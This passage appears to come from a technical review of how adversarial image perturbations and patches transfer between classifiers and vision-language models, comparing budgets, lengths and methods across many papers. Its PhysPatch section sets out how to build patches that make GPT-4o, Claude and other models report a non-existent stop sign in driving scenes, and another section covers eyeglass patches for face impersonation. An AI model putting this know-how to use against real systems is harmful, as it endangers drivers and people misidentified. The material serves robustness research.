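The main attack did not limit the size of the perturbation. It started from the original photograph and ran 100 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes to past gradients, with no penalty for moving away from the photograph. In practice, the learning rate, which scales Adam's steps, determined how far the image moved.

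The experiments measured the distance between the original and adversarial images as the root mean square deviation (RMSD), which is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by the square root of the number of values, on the 0 to 255 scale. The untargeted attacks on single models had an RMSD of about 23, while an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 cannot exceed 16. For a 224 by 224 image, that is an ℓ2 length of about 35 on the 0 to 1 scale, compared with a maximum of 24.3 at 16/255.

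With a very small learning rate, the root mean square deviation (RMSD) of the perturbations was between 1.2 and 1.6. These perturbations fooled the surrogate on every image, but the other networks classified 92% of the images correctly on average. At an RMSD of about 23, the other networks' average accuracy was only 20%, ranging from 5% to 39% depending on the pair of surrogate and target. With random noise of about the same RMSD, the five networks' accuracy was between 67% and 86%. So most of the effect came from the direction of the perturbation, although noise that strong also lowers accuracy somewhat.

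Liu and colleagues also tried one-step attacks at about the same RMSD. A single step along the rescaled gradient reduced the other networks' average accuracy to 18%, slightly below the 20% with Adam. A single sign step reduced it to 26.5%. These results don't support a general rule that one step transfers better than many.

The gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, with average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04. In Demontis and colleagues' formula, a cosine of 0.02 means that a transferred perturbation has about one-fiftieth of the effect of a direct one of the same length. That would help to explain why perturbations that fooled every surrogate barely affected other networks until they were many times larger. The cosines are still well above chance, since two random directions in an image of 150,528 values typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude.

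To test the effect of size alone, Liu and colleagues took one-step perturbations built on VGG-16 and enlarged them without changing their direction until they fooled ResNet-152 too. ResNet-152 had misclassified every image by the time the RMSD reached 81 for the rescaled gradient and 87 for the sign step, about a third of the pixel range. For one photograph, though, it returned to the correct label twice as the perturbation grew, before staying wrong. Enlarging a perturbation in a fixed direction usually helps the attacker, but it can also make a successful attack fail.

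Targeted attacks, by contrast, rarely transferred. For each photograph, the researchers picked a label unrelated to its content. Perturbations found with Adam, at an RMSD of about 23, made the surrogate predict that label every time, but the other networks did so only 0% to 4% of the time. Enlarging the perturbations to an RMSD of about 31 raised that range only to 0% to 5%.

They then built each attack on four networks at once and tested it on the fifth. They used Adam to minimise the loss of the four networks' averaged probabilities, in the hope that an image that works on several networks relies on something they share. The RMSD was again about 31, but the fifth network now gave the chosen label 46% of the time when it was ResNet-50, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. Attacks of almost the same size thus had very different success rates, and they differed only in how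 the attacker had found the perturbation. Untargeted attacks also improved, leaving the fifth network right on at most 6% of images at an RMSD of only about 17.

| Attack | Approximate RMSD | Result on networks not used to build it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted, one surrogate | 1.2 to 1.6 | 84% to 100% still correct |
| Untargeted, one surrogate | 23 | 5% to 39% still correct |
| Untargeted, four surrogates | 17 | 0% to 6% still correct |
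| Targeted, one surrogate | 23 | 0% to 4% gave the chosen label |
| Targeted, one surrogate | 31 | 0% to 5% gave the chosen label |
| Targeted, four surrogates | 31 | 11% to 46% gave the chosen label |

To find out why, Liu and colleagues mapped how each network labelled the images around one photograph of an anemone fish. They moved the image along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it. Every network gave the right label only in a central region, and the edges of these regions lined up closely. Farther out, the networks gave different wrong labels from one another, even the three ResNets. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the central region, but a targeted attack has to move it into the region for one chosen label, which another network may have somewhere else or not at all. No map contained more than 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which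 would also explain why one-step targeted attacks almost never produced the chosen label, even on their own surrogate. The maps cover only one photograph, so they are weak evidence for this explanation.

The researchers also sent their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they didn't know. By their own judgement, 2% of the images made using VGG-16 and 18% of those made using four networks received labels close to the target label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient Competition*, still describe success rates for targeted transfer as low and attribute this to differences between models' features and decision boundaries.

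### How 16/255 became the usual setting

Kurakin and colleagues used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels in most of their tables and 16 in the transfer tables. They did not explain why they chose 16, which was also the largest perturbation they used in training.

The limit of ε = 16/255 probably spread because researchers need to compare their attacks with published results, which gives them a strong reason to keep ε the same. In 2017, an iterative attack with momentum, which steps along a running total of past gradients, won both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at the NIPS machine-learning conference and became a standard baseline. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, run it with ε = 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255, and state that their baseline settings match the original papers. A large budget also makes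 the differences between attacks easier to see, because many of them have low success rates at small budgets.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) justifies the ℓ∞ limit by the requirement that a perturbation be imperceptible, but perturbations at 16/255 are often visible. Defence research also settled on smaller values, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so an attack at 16/255 exceeds what those networks were trained to resist. Critics can also object that a successful attack at 16/255 simply damaged the image. All three problems are smaller at 8/255 or 4/255.

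The move to smaller budgets is only partial. The 2025 attack on CLIP and DenseCLIP used 8/255, but Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark uses 16/255. Liu and Wang also use 16/255 in their main experiments, and use smaller budgets to check that their gains don't depend on a large one.

### A sweep from 4/255 to 14/255

Liu and Wang noticed that a perturbation often stops working when shifted a few pixels relative to the photograph. They suspected that such perturbations fit the surrogate too closely. At every step, their method, LI-Boost, makes 30 copies of the current perturbation, shifts each by up to six pixels, and averages the gradients. This steers the attack towards perturbations that still work when shifted slightly.

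They tested the momentum attack with and without LI-Boost on nine ImageNet models, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and budgets from 4/255 to 14/255. Their step size is a tenth of ε, so the attack's ten steps are just enough to reach the limit at every budget.

The momentum attack succeeded more often as the budget grew, both with and without LI-Boost. The version with LI-Boost was ahead at every budget, and its lead widened as ε grew. At 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255, it beat the ordinary version run with a budget 2/255 larger, which is a quarter more at 8/255 and a sixth more at 12/255. At 4/255 and 6/255, LI-Boost apparently helped less than an extra 2/255 of budget. At 16/255, the average success rate was 47.8% with LI-Boost and 35.6% without it. These averages include ResNet-50 itself, so the rates on unseen models are somewhat lower.

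Other changes of method can matter much more. At 16/255, with the same surrogate and the same nine models, an attack that cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them before computing each gradient, averaged 83.7%, and LI-Boost raised that to 91.0%. Liu and Wang ran the budget sweep only on the momentum attack, so we can't tell how much extra ε the block-shuffling attack's lead is equivalent to. But its success rate was more than twice the momentum attack's at the same ε, so transfer depends heavily on the method as well as the budget.

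LI-Boost needs 30 times as many gradients as the momentum attack, so Liu and Wang also ran the momentum attack for 300 steps instead of ten to make the computation equal. The extra steps barely helped on unseen models and sometimes hurt, as on Inception v3, where success fell from 34.5% to 30.4%. This is consistent with Kurakin and colleagues' explanation that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate. Mi, Zhong and Li (2026) likewise report in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* that repeated optimisation tends to specialise a perturbation to the surrogate's local gradients. With ε fixed, more computation on the same surrogate helps transfer only if it is used for a search that depends less closely on that surrogate.

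## Transfer at equal perturbation length

Any perturbation δ can be written as d · u, where d is its length, measured as the root-mean-square change, and u is its direction, a pattern with a root-mean-square change of 1. The direction determines which pixel values go up, which go down, and by how much relative to one another. The budget ε caps the largest change to any single value but fixes neither length nor direction, so two attacks that both respect ε = 16/255 can differ in length by a factor of two. If one of them transfers better, the reason may be a better direction or a greater length along a similar direction.

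Most studies of this question measure length as the root-mean-square change per value on the 0 to 255 scale, as Liu and colleagues did in 2016. At ε = 16/255, the length can't exceed 16.

### How much of the budget an attack uses

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, compared perturbation lengths on ImageNet classifiers at ε = 16/255. The root-mean-square change per color value, on the 0 to 255 scale, is typically about 7 for PGD, about 12 for its momentum variants and about 16 for the one-step fast gradient sign method. For a 224 by 224 image, these are ℓ2 norms of about 10.7, 18.3 and 24.3 on the 0 to 1 scale.

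Chen and colleagues explain PGD's short perturbations by the shape of the gradient, which is very large for a few pixels and close to zero for most. But a sign step moves a pixel by the full step size α even when the slope is tiny. The shortfall probably comes from slopes near zero that change sign between steps, moving a pixel up and then back down. With the common setting of ten steps of 1.6/255, a value that always moves the same way ends 16 levels from its original, while values that move up or down at random end about 5 levels away on average (1.6 × √10). PGD's 7 is closer to 5. Momentum's running total of gradients changes sign less often, so more of its steps add up.

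PGD used far more of the allowed perturbation in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where 86.9% of values ended at the limit. They attacked a model trained to resist PGD, and such training probably makes gradients steadier from one step to the next.

### Three experiments at ε = 16/255

Chen and colleagues then tested whether perturbation length explains differences in transfer. They used seven attacks that differ only in how they turn the surrogate's gradients into steps. One was plain gradient descent, two used forms of momentum, three came from the Adam family of optimisers, and the last combined momentum with an adjustment for how much the gradients vary. The surrogates were VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121. The success rate was the average error rate of nine target models, six of them ordinary classifiers and three trained on adversarial examples.

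In the first experiment, every attack ran until the surrogate's loss reached the same value. The Adam family produced the longest perturbations and transferred best with every surrogate, while the two momentum attacks produced the shortest and transferred worst. Momentum attacks usually transfer better than plain PGD. They probably did worse here because they reach a given loss in fewer steps and so stopped earlier. The variance-adjusted attack transferred better than plain gradient descent even though its perturbations were slightly shorter.

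A correlation like this could have some other cause, so the researchers next intervened on length. They added a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original image:

L′ = L(f(x), y) + γ · ‖x − x_org‖₂

Here γ sets the strength of the reward. They again stopped each attack at the same cross-entropy loss. The perturbations were longer, and transfer improved for all seven attacks on all four surrogates. This is better evidence than the correlation, although the extra term also changes the search path and so may slightly change the perturbation's direction.

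In the third experiment, each attack stopped when its perturbation reached a length of 15. The attacks no longer differed much, and nearly all of them had about the same success rate for a given surrogate.

That result shows that the choice of update rule has little effect on the quality of the direction, but not that direction is unimportant, because the experiment didn't vary direction much. A length of 15 is very close to the maximum of 16. If every value were either untouched or at the limit, 88% of them would have to be at the limit, so two perturbations of this length differ mainly in their signs. All seven attacks took those signs from the same network's gradients.

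### Length and commercial image services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, found a similar pattern when they sent altered images to the commercial image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu, whose models and training data they didn't know. For each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying gender, they altered 200 original images using 180 combinations of surrogate model and attack, which produced 36,000 images. The services return several labels with confidence scores, so in the object task they counted an image as misclassified if no sufficiently confident label matched the original class.

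On the object task, the correlation between misclassification and the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was above 0.8. For the ℓ∞ norm it was at most 0.41, and the paper attributes most of that to the overlap between the two norms. The ℓ2 correlation is strong partly because three of the attacks search for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, so their perturbations are very short and transfer very poorly.

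Their follow-up test used random patterns instead of gradients. Each pattern raised or lowered every value by 0.1 (about 25 brightness levels), and they kept drawing new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. The table compares the results with the average over all their attacks built on ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Average attack | Random ±0.1 pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
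| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% |

Random patterns outperformed the average attack on every service, which shows how much effect length alone can have. But Liu and colleagues' 2016 noise tests showed that noise this strong also makes a photograph harder to recognise, so these misclassifications may have little to do with weaknesses that the surrogate and the service share.

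### Why one-step attacks out-transferred PGD

Kurakin and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method transfers better than iterative attacks, and suspected that the iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate. Mao and colleagues saw the same ordering on the commercial services, where the fast gradient sign method's misclassification rate was about seven percentage points above PGD's. They give a similar explanation, arguing that an attack transfers worse if it draws too much information from the surrogate, and that the gradient at the original image is probably the most transferable part of that information.

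Chen and colleagues have a simpler explanation, which is that the one-step perturbation is more than twice as long.

Comparing the attacks at equal length would distinguish between these explanations, and Liu and colleagues' 2016 experiments come close to that comparison. At about the same length, a single sign step transferred slightly worse than 100 steps of Adam. Length therefore seems to explain most of the one-step advantage, at least for untargeted attacks on these networks. Overfitting probably also plays some part, as Liu and Wang's 300-step runs suggested.

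The ordering also depends on what counts as success. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, measured how far the correct label falls in the target's ranking of all labels, not only whether it loses first place. By that measure, stronger iterative attacks transferred better than weaker ones. They argue that the usual losses favour fooling a network quickly over pushing the correct label as far down as possible.

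The one-step advantage still appears in recent tests. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16/255, the one-step attack fooled VGG-16 on 54.6% of images and the plain iterative attack on 36.5%. The one-step attack also had a higher success rate on the six other undefended targets. On ResNet-50 itself, it fooled the model on only 49.2% of images, compared with 99.6% for the iterative attack.

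### Attacks that length can't explain

The one-step attack's perturbation is already as long as ε allows, except where pixel values reach the ends of their range. Many attacks clearly beat it at the same ε, so their directions must be better. The best attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image. It fooled VGG-16 on 98.8% of images and ViT, a transformer-based classifier, on 90.6%. The one-step attack fooled ViT on 11.9%.

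Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, measured the transfer and visibility of 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all their undefended classifiers labelled correctly. The table shows five of the attacks, all built on versions of ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255. The lengths are approximate, converted from the paper's average signal-to-noise ratios.

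| Attack | Approximate length | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 10.0 | 43.6% | 79.6% | 72.7% |
| Diverse inputs | 10.2 | 69.8% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Intermediate-level attack | 12.5 | 72.3% | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| Momentum | 14.6 | 55.8% | 85.7% | 78.1% |
| PGD-trained surrogate | 15.1 | 66.0% | 77.7% | 68.7% |

The diverse-inputs attack randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. Its perturbations are almost exactly as long as PGD's, but they fooled VGG-19 on 99.1% of images, compared with 72.7% for PGD. Momentum perturbations are over 40% longer than those from diverse inputs but transferred less well to all three targets. The perturbations in the last row come from a surrogate trained to resist attack. They were the longest of the five but did worse than PGD's on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. Against one target that was also trained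 to resist attack, they succeeded 62.0% of the time, compared with 22.1% for PGD's. How well a direction transfers therefore depends on the target, as we would expect from gradient alignment.

Zhao and colleagues also found that nearly every transfer attack they tested was more visible than PGD. So perturbation length tends to rise with transfer across published attacks, though it doesn't reliably rank them by how well they transfer. Matching only ε when comparing attacks therefore favors those with longer perturbations.

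### Trading direction for length inside the network

The intermediate-level attack in that table is based on an argument about length and direction. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019), Huang, Katsman and colleagues argued that the direction found by an ordinary attack is only a rough guide to what will fool other models, so an attacker should accept a somewhat different direction in exchange for a longer perturbation. Lengthening the perturbation in pixels makes it more visible, but lengthening it in a network's middle layers need not, because a small change to the image can cause a large change in the features there (the numbers that a layer computes from the image).

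The attack first runs PGD or a similar attack on image x to get an adversarial example x′, then records the resulting shift in the features at a chosen layer l, Δ′ = F_l(x′) − F_l(x). It then starts again from x and searches, within the same ε, for an image x″ whose own shift Δ″ has the largest dot product with Δ′. The dot product grows when Δ″ gets longer and when it points closer to the direction of Δ′, so the search can accept a less closely aligned shift if it is longer. A second version of the loss weights length and direction separately, which gave slightly better transfer but needed tuning for each model.

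With Inception v3 as the surrogate and ε = 0.06, a diverse-inputs attack reduced Inception v4's accuracy on ImageNet to 50.2%. Refining the attack at a middle layer lowered the accuracy to 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, refinement gave a smaller gain over a momentum attack, reducing DenseNet-121's accuracy from 35.1% to 30.4%.

Huang and colleagues tried to find out why the choice of layer mattered. They estimated a "best transfer direction" by attacking four models at once, and compared an ordinary attack's direction with it at each layer of ResNet-18. The two agreed more closely in later layers, so the ordinary attack is a better guide there. When they used the four-model perturbation as the guide instead, transfer improved most at the early layers, where the ordinary guide had been worst. The last few layers worked poorly for a different reason. They think the surrogate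 becomes too linear there to resemble other models.

Zhao and colleagues found that the intermediate-level attack's perturbations were also about a quarter longer than PGD's in pixel space, so part of its improvement over PGD may come from this extra length. Length can't explain all of it, because the momentum attack's perturbations were even longer but transferred less.

### Scoring a direction by the length it needs

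A success rate at a fixed ε reflects both the size of the perturbation and how well the surrogate guides the attack. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, illustrate this with a robust surrogate and a weak target. Fooling the robust surrogate takes a large perturbation, which would fool almost any weak model, so the high success rate is little evidence that the surrogate was a good guide.

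Their alternative keeps only the direction from each attack. They move the image along that direction and record the shortest distance at which the target's answer changes. In practice an attacker would need a few queries to the target to find that distance, so the method shows transfer attacks at their best. They then place the average distance on a scale between two reference attacks:

T = (d_query − d_transfer) / (d_query − d_white)

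Here d_white is the average distance for white-box attacks on the target itself, and d_query is the average for attacks that learn only from the target's answers, using 2,000 queries per image. A score of 1 means the surrogate was as useful as the target's own weights. A score of 0 means the transfer attack did only as well as querying, and a negative score means it did worse. If querying needed an average length of 10 and the white-box attack 0.2, a transfer attack that needed 5 would score 0.51, and one that needed 12 would score −0.20.

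They tested 48 ImageNet models as surrogates and as targets on 100 images, excluding surrogates with the same type of architecture as the target. Before the main experiments, they varied ε and plotted success against the actual length of the perturbation. For a given attack, the curves were nearly the same across the range of ε they tried, so the choice of ε made almost no difference to success at equal perturbation length.

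The choice of surrogate made a large difference. For the diverse-inputs attack, the average score was 0.52 with the best surrogate for each image and −0.16 with a random one. For one photograph of a tram, the best surrogate's direction fooled the target at a length of 6.9. A random surrogate's direction fooled it only at 33.3, and the worst surrogate's only at 128.7, about half the pixel range. Of these three, only the best surrogate's direction could have succeeded at ε = 16/255.

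No single surrogate was best for every image, even against one target. But Maho and colleagues could predict good surrogates fairly well by combining two measures: how closely the surrogate's outputs on 200 ordinary images matched the target's, and how short perturbations in the surrogate's directions could be while still fooling the attacker's other models. Surrogates chosen this way scored 0.40. Directions from ordinary white-box attacks, which are not designed to transfer, scored at most 0.29 even with the best surrogate.

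### Newer evaluations

Some later work seems to contradict the claim that length matters. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested 3,500 combinations of attack, budget, surrogate and target on four sets of medical images. The correlation between ℓ2 length and success was 0.03. Raising ε from 2/255 to 32/255 increased average transfer between convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%.

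These figures are weak evidence about transfer, however, because Curl and colleagues used models trained on the ImageNet labels and didn't retrain them on the medical ones. The models probably misclassify most of the unaltered medical images too, which would explain why the success rate was already high at the smallest budget and had little room to rise.

Others have questioned whether attacks should be compared at equal perturbation length. *Frame the adversary* (2026) compares attacks whose allowed sets have different shapes and matches the sets by volume, which it describes as common practice. Sets of equal volume can differ in the longest perturbation they allow. An ellipse with semi-axes of 4 and 1 has the same area as a circle of radius 2, but it allows a perturbation twice as long.

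### Does the result extend to unbounded attacks?

None of these experiments used ε = 1, so applying the equal-length result to unbounded attacks is an extrapolation. Chen and colleagues tested only 16/255, and Maho and colleagues used 8/255 for their main tests. The targets were image classifiers from before 2025 or commercial services as they were around 2022, and none was a vision-language model.

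One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggests that an unbounded search finds worse directions than a bounded one, even when the perturbations have equal length. They trained generators, networks that produce a perturbation for any image in a single pass, under limits from 4/255 to 32/255, then tested each generator at every limit. Generators trained at moderate limits, between 8/255 and 16/255, transferred best even when tested at larger limits, so a looser limit in training had led to worse directions. Generators learn differently from PGD, so this doesn't strictly conflict with the finding that the ε used in the search doesn't matter at equal length. It does leave open whether directions hold up as ε grows.

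An unbounded attack can also use the longer perturbations needed when the surrogate is poor. But a perturbation of length 128.7 leaves little of the photograph, so a wrong answer is hardly surprising. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends untargeted tests at 4/255 for this reason. Extra length helps much less when the attacker wants a particular answer, as Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks showed.

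Without the bound, a perturbation's length is also a poorer guide to how its changes are spread over the image. At ε = 16/255, a perturbation of length 15 must change almost every value in the image. At ε = 1, an attacker can reach the same length by changing about 0.35% of the values across the full pixel range. Such concentrated changes can also transfer. *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes iterative attacks on AlexNet that altered only selected regions of each photograph. The perturbations had smaller norms than whole-image ones and still fooled ResNet-50.

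## Patches: unlimited pixel values in a limited area

Most adversarial patches have no limit on their pixel values, so researchers can use them to test how well an attack without an ε transfers to models it wasn't built on.

### One sticker for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the attack. They wanted a sticker that would make an image classifier answer "toaster" whatever else was in the picture, and they searched for the patch p that solves

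maximise over p: E [ log P(target class | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here A pastes the patch onto image x at location l after applying a transformation t, such as rotation or rescaling. E is the average over many images, locations and transformations. Each step of the search places the patch on different photographs at different locations, angles and sizes, so the result can't depend on the details of one scene.

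The experiments used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19. In the first design, the researchers built and tested the patch on a single network. In the second, they built one patch on all five networks and averaged its success across them. In the third, they built the patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth. They repeated each test at a range of patch sizes, pasting the patch at random positions on 400 test images per size. As a control, they pasted a photograph of a real toaster, which did much worse than the optimised patches.

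A patch must be much larger to work on an unseen network, for a chosen class and on any image, than to fool a known network on a single image. Brown and colleagues compare their patches with an attack that fooled a network on most CIFAR-10 images by changing one pixel, 0.1% of the image. That attack was untargeted, had access to the network and was tailored to each image, so transfer explains only part of the difference in size. A test with a printed patch shows the effect of transfer more clearly. On VGG-16, one of the networks used to build the patch, a small sticker next to a banana changed the classification from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. The same patch had some effect on Demitasse, a phone app the researchers had not used to build it, but only when the patch filled a significant part of the picture.

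Brown and colleagues think the attack works because a classifier must give one label to a photograph that may contain several objects, so it learns to pick out the most conspicuous one. They think the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. If they are right, we have reason to expect the attack to transfer to other models, because every ImageNet classifier has the same task.

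### Area as a budget

A patch attack can set pixels to any value, so its only limit is the number of pixels it can change. If a patch covers a share a of an image with n values, its greatest ℓ2 length is √(a·n). A whole-image perturbation with budget ε can reach ε·√n. The two are equal when a = ε², which is 0.4% of the image at ε = 16/255. On a linear model with equal weights, the greatest effects of the patch and the whole-image perturbation are proportional to a·n and ε·n, so they are equal when a = ε, or 6.3% of the image at 16/255. Area therefore limits a patch attack as ε limits a whole-image attack, but the area equivalent to a given ε depends on whether the model's output is affected more by the perturbation's length or by its total change.

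If a patch is limited in both area and how much each pixel value can change, the perturbation's greatest length is ε·√(a·n), and its greatest effect on the linear model is proportional to ε·a·n. Doubling the side of a square patch quadruples its area, which doubles the greatest length and quadruples the greatest linear effect, while doubling ε doubles both.

In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) built patches for 100 target classes on ResNet-50 and tested them on the same network, varying size, rotation and position. Size had the largest effect, and success fell steeply once the patch's side was shorter than about 30% of the image's side, or 9% of its area. Patches built at large sizes also held up better when shrunk than small patches did when enlarged. The researchers suggest that a larger patch relies less on individual pixels. All of these tests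 used a single network, so they don't show how patch size affects transfer.

Fendley and colleagues then made patches partly transparent, which adds a second limit that an attacker can trade against area. A patch pixel with opacity M, between 0 and 1, changes the image by M·(p − x), which can't be larger than M. Opacity therefore limits the change per value much as ε does. A 100×100 patch at 25% opacity could have the same effect on the linear model as an opaque 50×50 patch, with half the ℓ2 length.

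Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* that a patch's visibility also depends on the limits on both area and pixel change. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) allows large pixel changes but hides them by placing the patch where the image has a lot of texture and preserving each pixel's base colour. Dutta and Zhang argue that a patch needs unbounded changes to produce a chosen answer. Their attacks have access to the target model's weights, and attacks on other models give reason to doubt that unbounded changes are strictly necessary.

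### Varying both limits: PhysPatch

In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) kept their patches within a tight pixel limit and still made models they had no access to give the answers they had chosen. They took 992 photographs without stop signs from nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, and asked vision-language models to describe the object most likely to influence the car's next driving decision. The attack succeeded if the model described a stop sign, which GPT-4o judged by scoring how closely the answer matched the target description. Without a patch, the success rate was 0% for every model, so the models would not have made these errors anyway.

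The surrogates were three versions of CLIP's image encoder, which computes features from an image. The attack worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o drew a picture of the target scene and, for each photograph, chose a surface where someone could plausibly paste an advertisement, such as the side of a parked vehicle.
2. The attack changed the pixels on that surface to make the photograph's features resemble those of the drawn picture. It compared both a summary of the whole image and a compressed version of the features for its separate parts.
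3. Each step used a random crop of the photograph that always included the centre of the patch, because a crop without the patch gives no gradient to follow.
4. The region shrank during the search, following the gradient, until it covered about as many pixels as a 120×120 square. That is 1% of a 1600×900 photograph.

The search took 300 steps of 1/255 and kept every pixel value within 16/255 of the surface underneath. The success rate was 40.3% on GPT-4o, 37.2% on LLaMA-3.2-90B-Vision and 14.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.

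Guo and colleagues tested the two limits by changing one at a time on a sample of 100 photographs. The tables give the percentage of photographs on which the attack succeeded. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of the altered images with those of the originals. Lower values mean less visible damage. In the first table, ε is 16/255.

| Patch side (pixels) | Share of image | LLaMA-3.2-90B-Vision | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | FID |
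| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 0.56% | 38 | 33 | 13 | 21 | 3.14 |
| 120 | 1.00% | 42 | 36 | 14 | 26 | 3.72 |
| 150 | 1.56% | 47 | 42 | 14 | 30 | 5.07 |

In the second table, the patch side is 120 pixels.

| Budget ε | LLaMA-3.2-90B-Vision | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 20 | 18 | 4 | 10 | 2.19 |
| 8/255 | 36 | 31 | 11 | 22 | 3.05 |
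| 16/255 | 42 | 36 | 14 | 26 | 3.72 |
| 32/255 | 44 | 39 | 16 | 29 | 4.96 |
| 64/255 | 48 | 41 | 17 | 31 | 5.63 |

Every increase in ε raised success on every model, but the gains became much smaller at larger values. Averaged over the four models, success rose from 13% to 25% between 4/255 and 8/255, but only from 32% to 34% between 32/255 and 64/255. A difference of two or three points on one model could be chance, since repeating the default attack with different random seeds gave standard deviations of up to about 2 points. Chance is a less likely explanation for success rising in all 16 comparisons.

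Enlarging the patch raised attack success more than doubling ε did. Increasing the patch's side from 120 to 150 pixels adds 56% to its area and 25% to the perturbation's greatest possible length, and it raised average success from 29.5% to 33.3%. Doubling ε from 16/255 to 32/255 doubles the greatest possible length but raised success only to 32.0%. The two changes affected image quality about equally, with an FID of 5.07 for the larger patch and 4.96 for the larger ε. Against Claude Sonnet 4, however, the success rate stayed at 13% or 14% at all three patch sizes.

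The sweep ends at 64/255, a quarter of the pixel range, so it does not include an unbounded patch. The curve shows no sign of falling by that point, but it gives little reason to expect a large gain beyond it. An unbounded run would probably also have needed more than 300 steps of 1/255.

The attack method affected success far more than either limit did. Guo and colleagues adapted eight earlier attacks to use the same patch size, ε of 16/255 and surrogate models as PhysPatch. In the full test, AttackVLM, a 2023 method, had a success rate of 1.7% on GPT-4o and 2.0% on LLaMA-3.2-90B-Vision, compared with 40.3% and 37.2% for PhysPatch. Raising ε from 4/255 to 64/255 increased PhysPatch's average success rate less than threefold. All four models in the sweeps date from 2024 or 2025, so the absolute rates may not hold for newer ones.

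They also printed patches for ten real street scenes, after adding loss terms that favour smooth patterns and printable colours. On GPT-4o, the patches worked in five scenes as digital edits and in two after being printed and photographed. On Claude Sonnet 4, the number fell from two to one. Ten scenes are too few for a reliable rate, but the patches worked in fewer scenes after printing on all four models.

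### When a bounded patch beats an unbounded one

Few experiments keep the area fixed and remove the pixel limit. Brown and colleagues came close when they constrained their patch to look like a tie-dye peace sign and found that it kept much of its effectiveness, but they did not test a range of ε values.

Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, tested whether patches built on one face-recognition model also fool others. Such a model turns each photograph into a feature vector and treats two photographs as the same person if their vectors are close enough. Xiao and colleagues tried to make one person pass for another by changing only the pixels in an area shaped like an eyeglass frame. They built the patches on ArcFace with momentum, random transformations and smoothed gradients, all of which usually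 help transfer, and then tested them on CosFace and FaceNet.

When the region was fixed and only ε changed, success on the two unseen models rose until ε reached about 40/255 and then fell, and a patch limited to 40/255 transferred better than one allowed the full 255. Since the larger limit also allows every patch that the smaller one does, the fall must come from which patch the search finds. Xiao and colleagues interpret it as overfitting to the surrogate.

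A second experiment supports that reading. The search usually starts from the attacker's own face. When Xiao and colleagues started it from the target person's face instead, with the same region and surrogate, transfer improved substantially. The unbounded search from the attacker's face could also have produced the better patch, but it did not find it.

PhysPatch's success was still rising at an ε of 64/255, while the face patches had begun to get worse at a smaller ε. The number of surrogates may explain the difference, since PhysPatch used three encoders and the face attack used only one. Liu and colleagues' 2016 attacks transferred much better from four surrogates than from one. But the tasks and losses also differ, and neither study varied the number of surrogates along with ε.

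### Limiting what the patch looks like

Xiao and colleagues' remedy was to require the patch to look like part of a face, with no limit on how much each pixel can change. They used StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic faces from a list of numbers called a latent vector. The attack adjusts the latent vector s instead of the pixels, and the patch is the part of the generated face h(s) that falls inside the eyeglass frame.

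The table gives impersonation success rates on 400 pairs of celebrity photographs, with ArcFace as the surrogate. Face++ and Aliyun are commercial services whose models the researchers couldn't inspect. The pixel patches have an ε of 40/255.

| Patch in the eyeglass region | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The target person's own face, pasted in | 47.3% | 37.0% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 9.0% |
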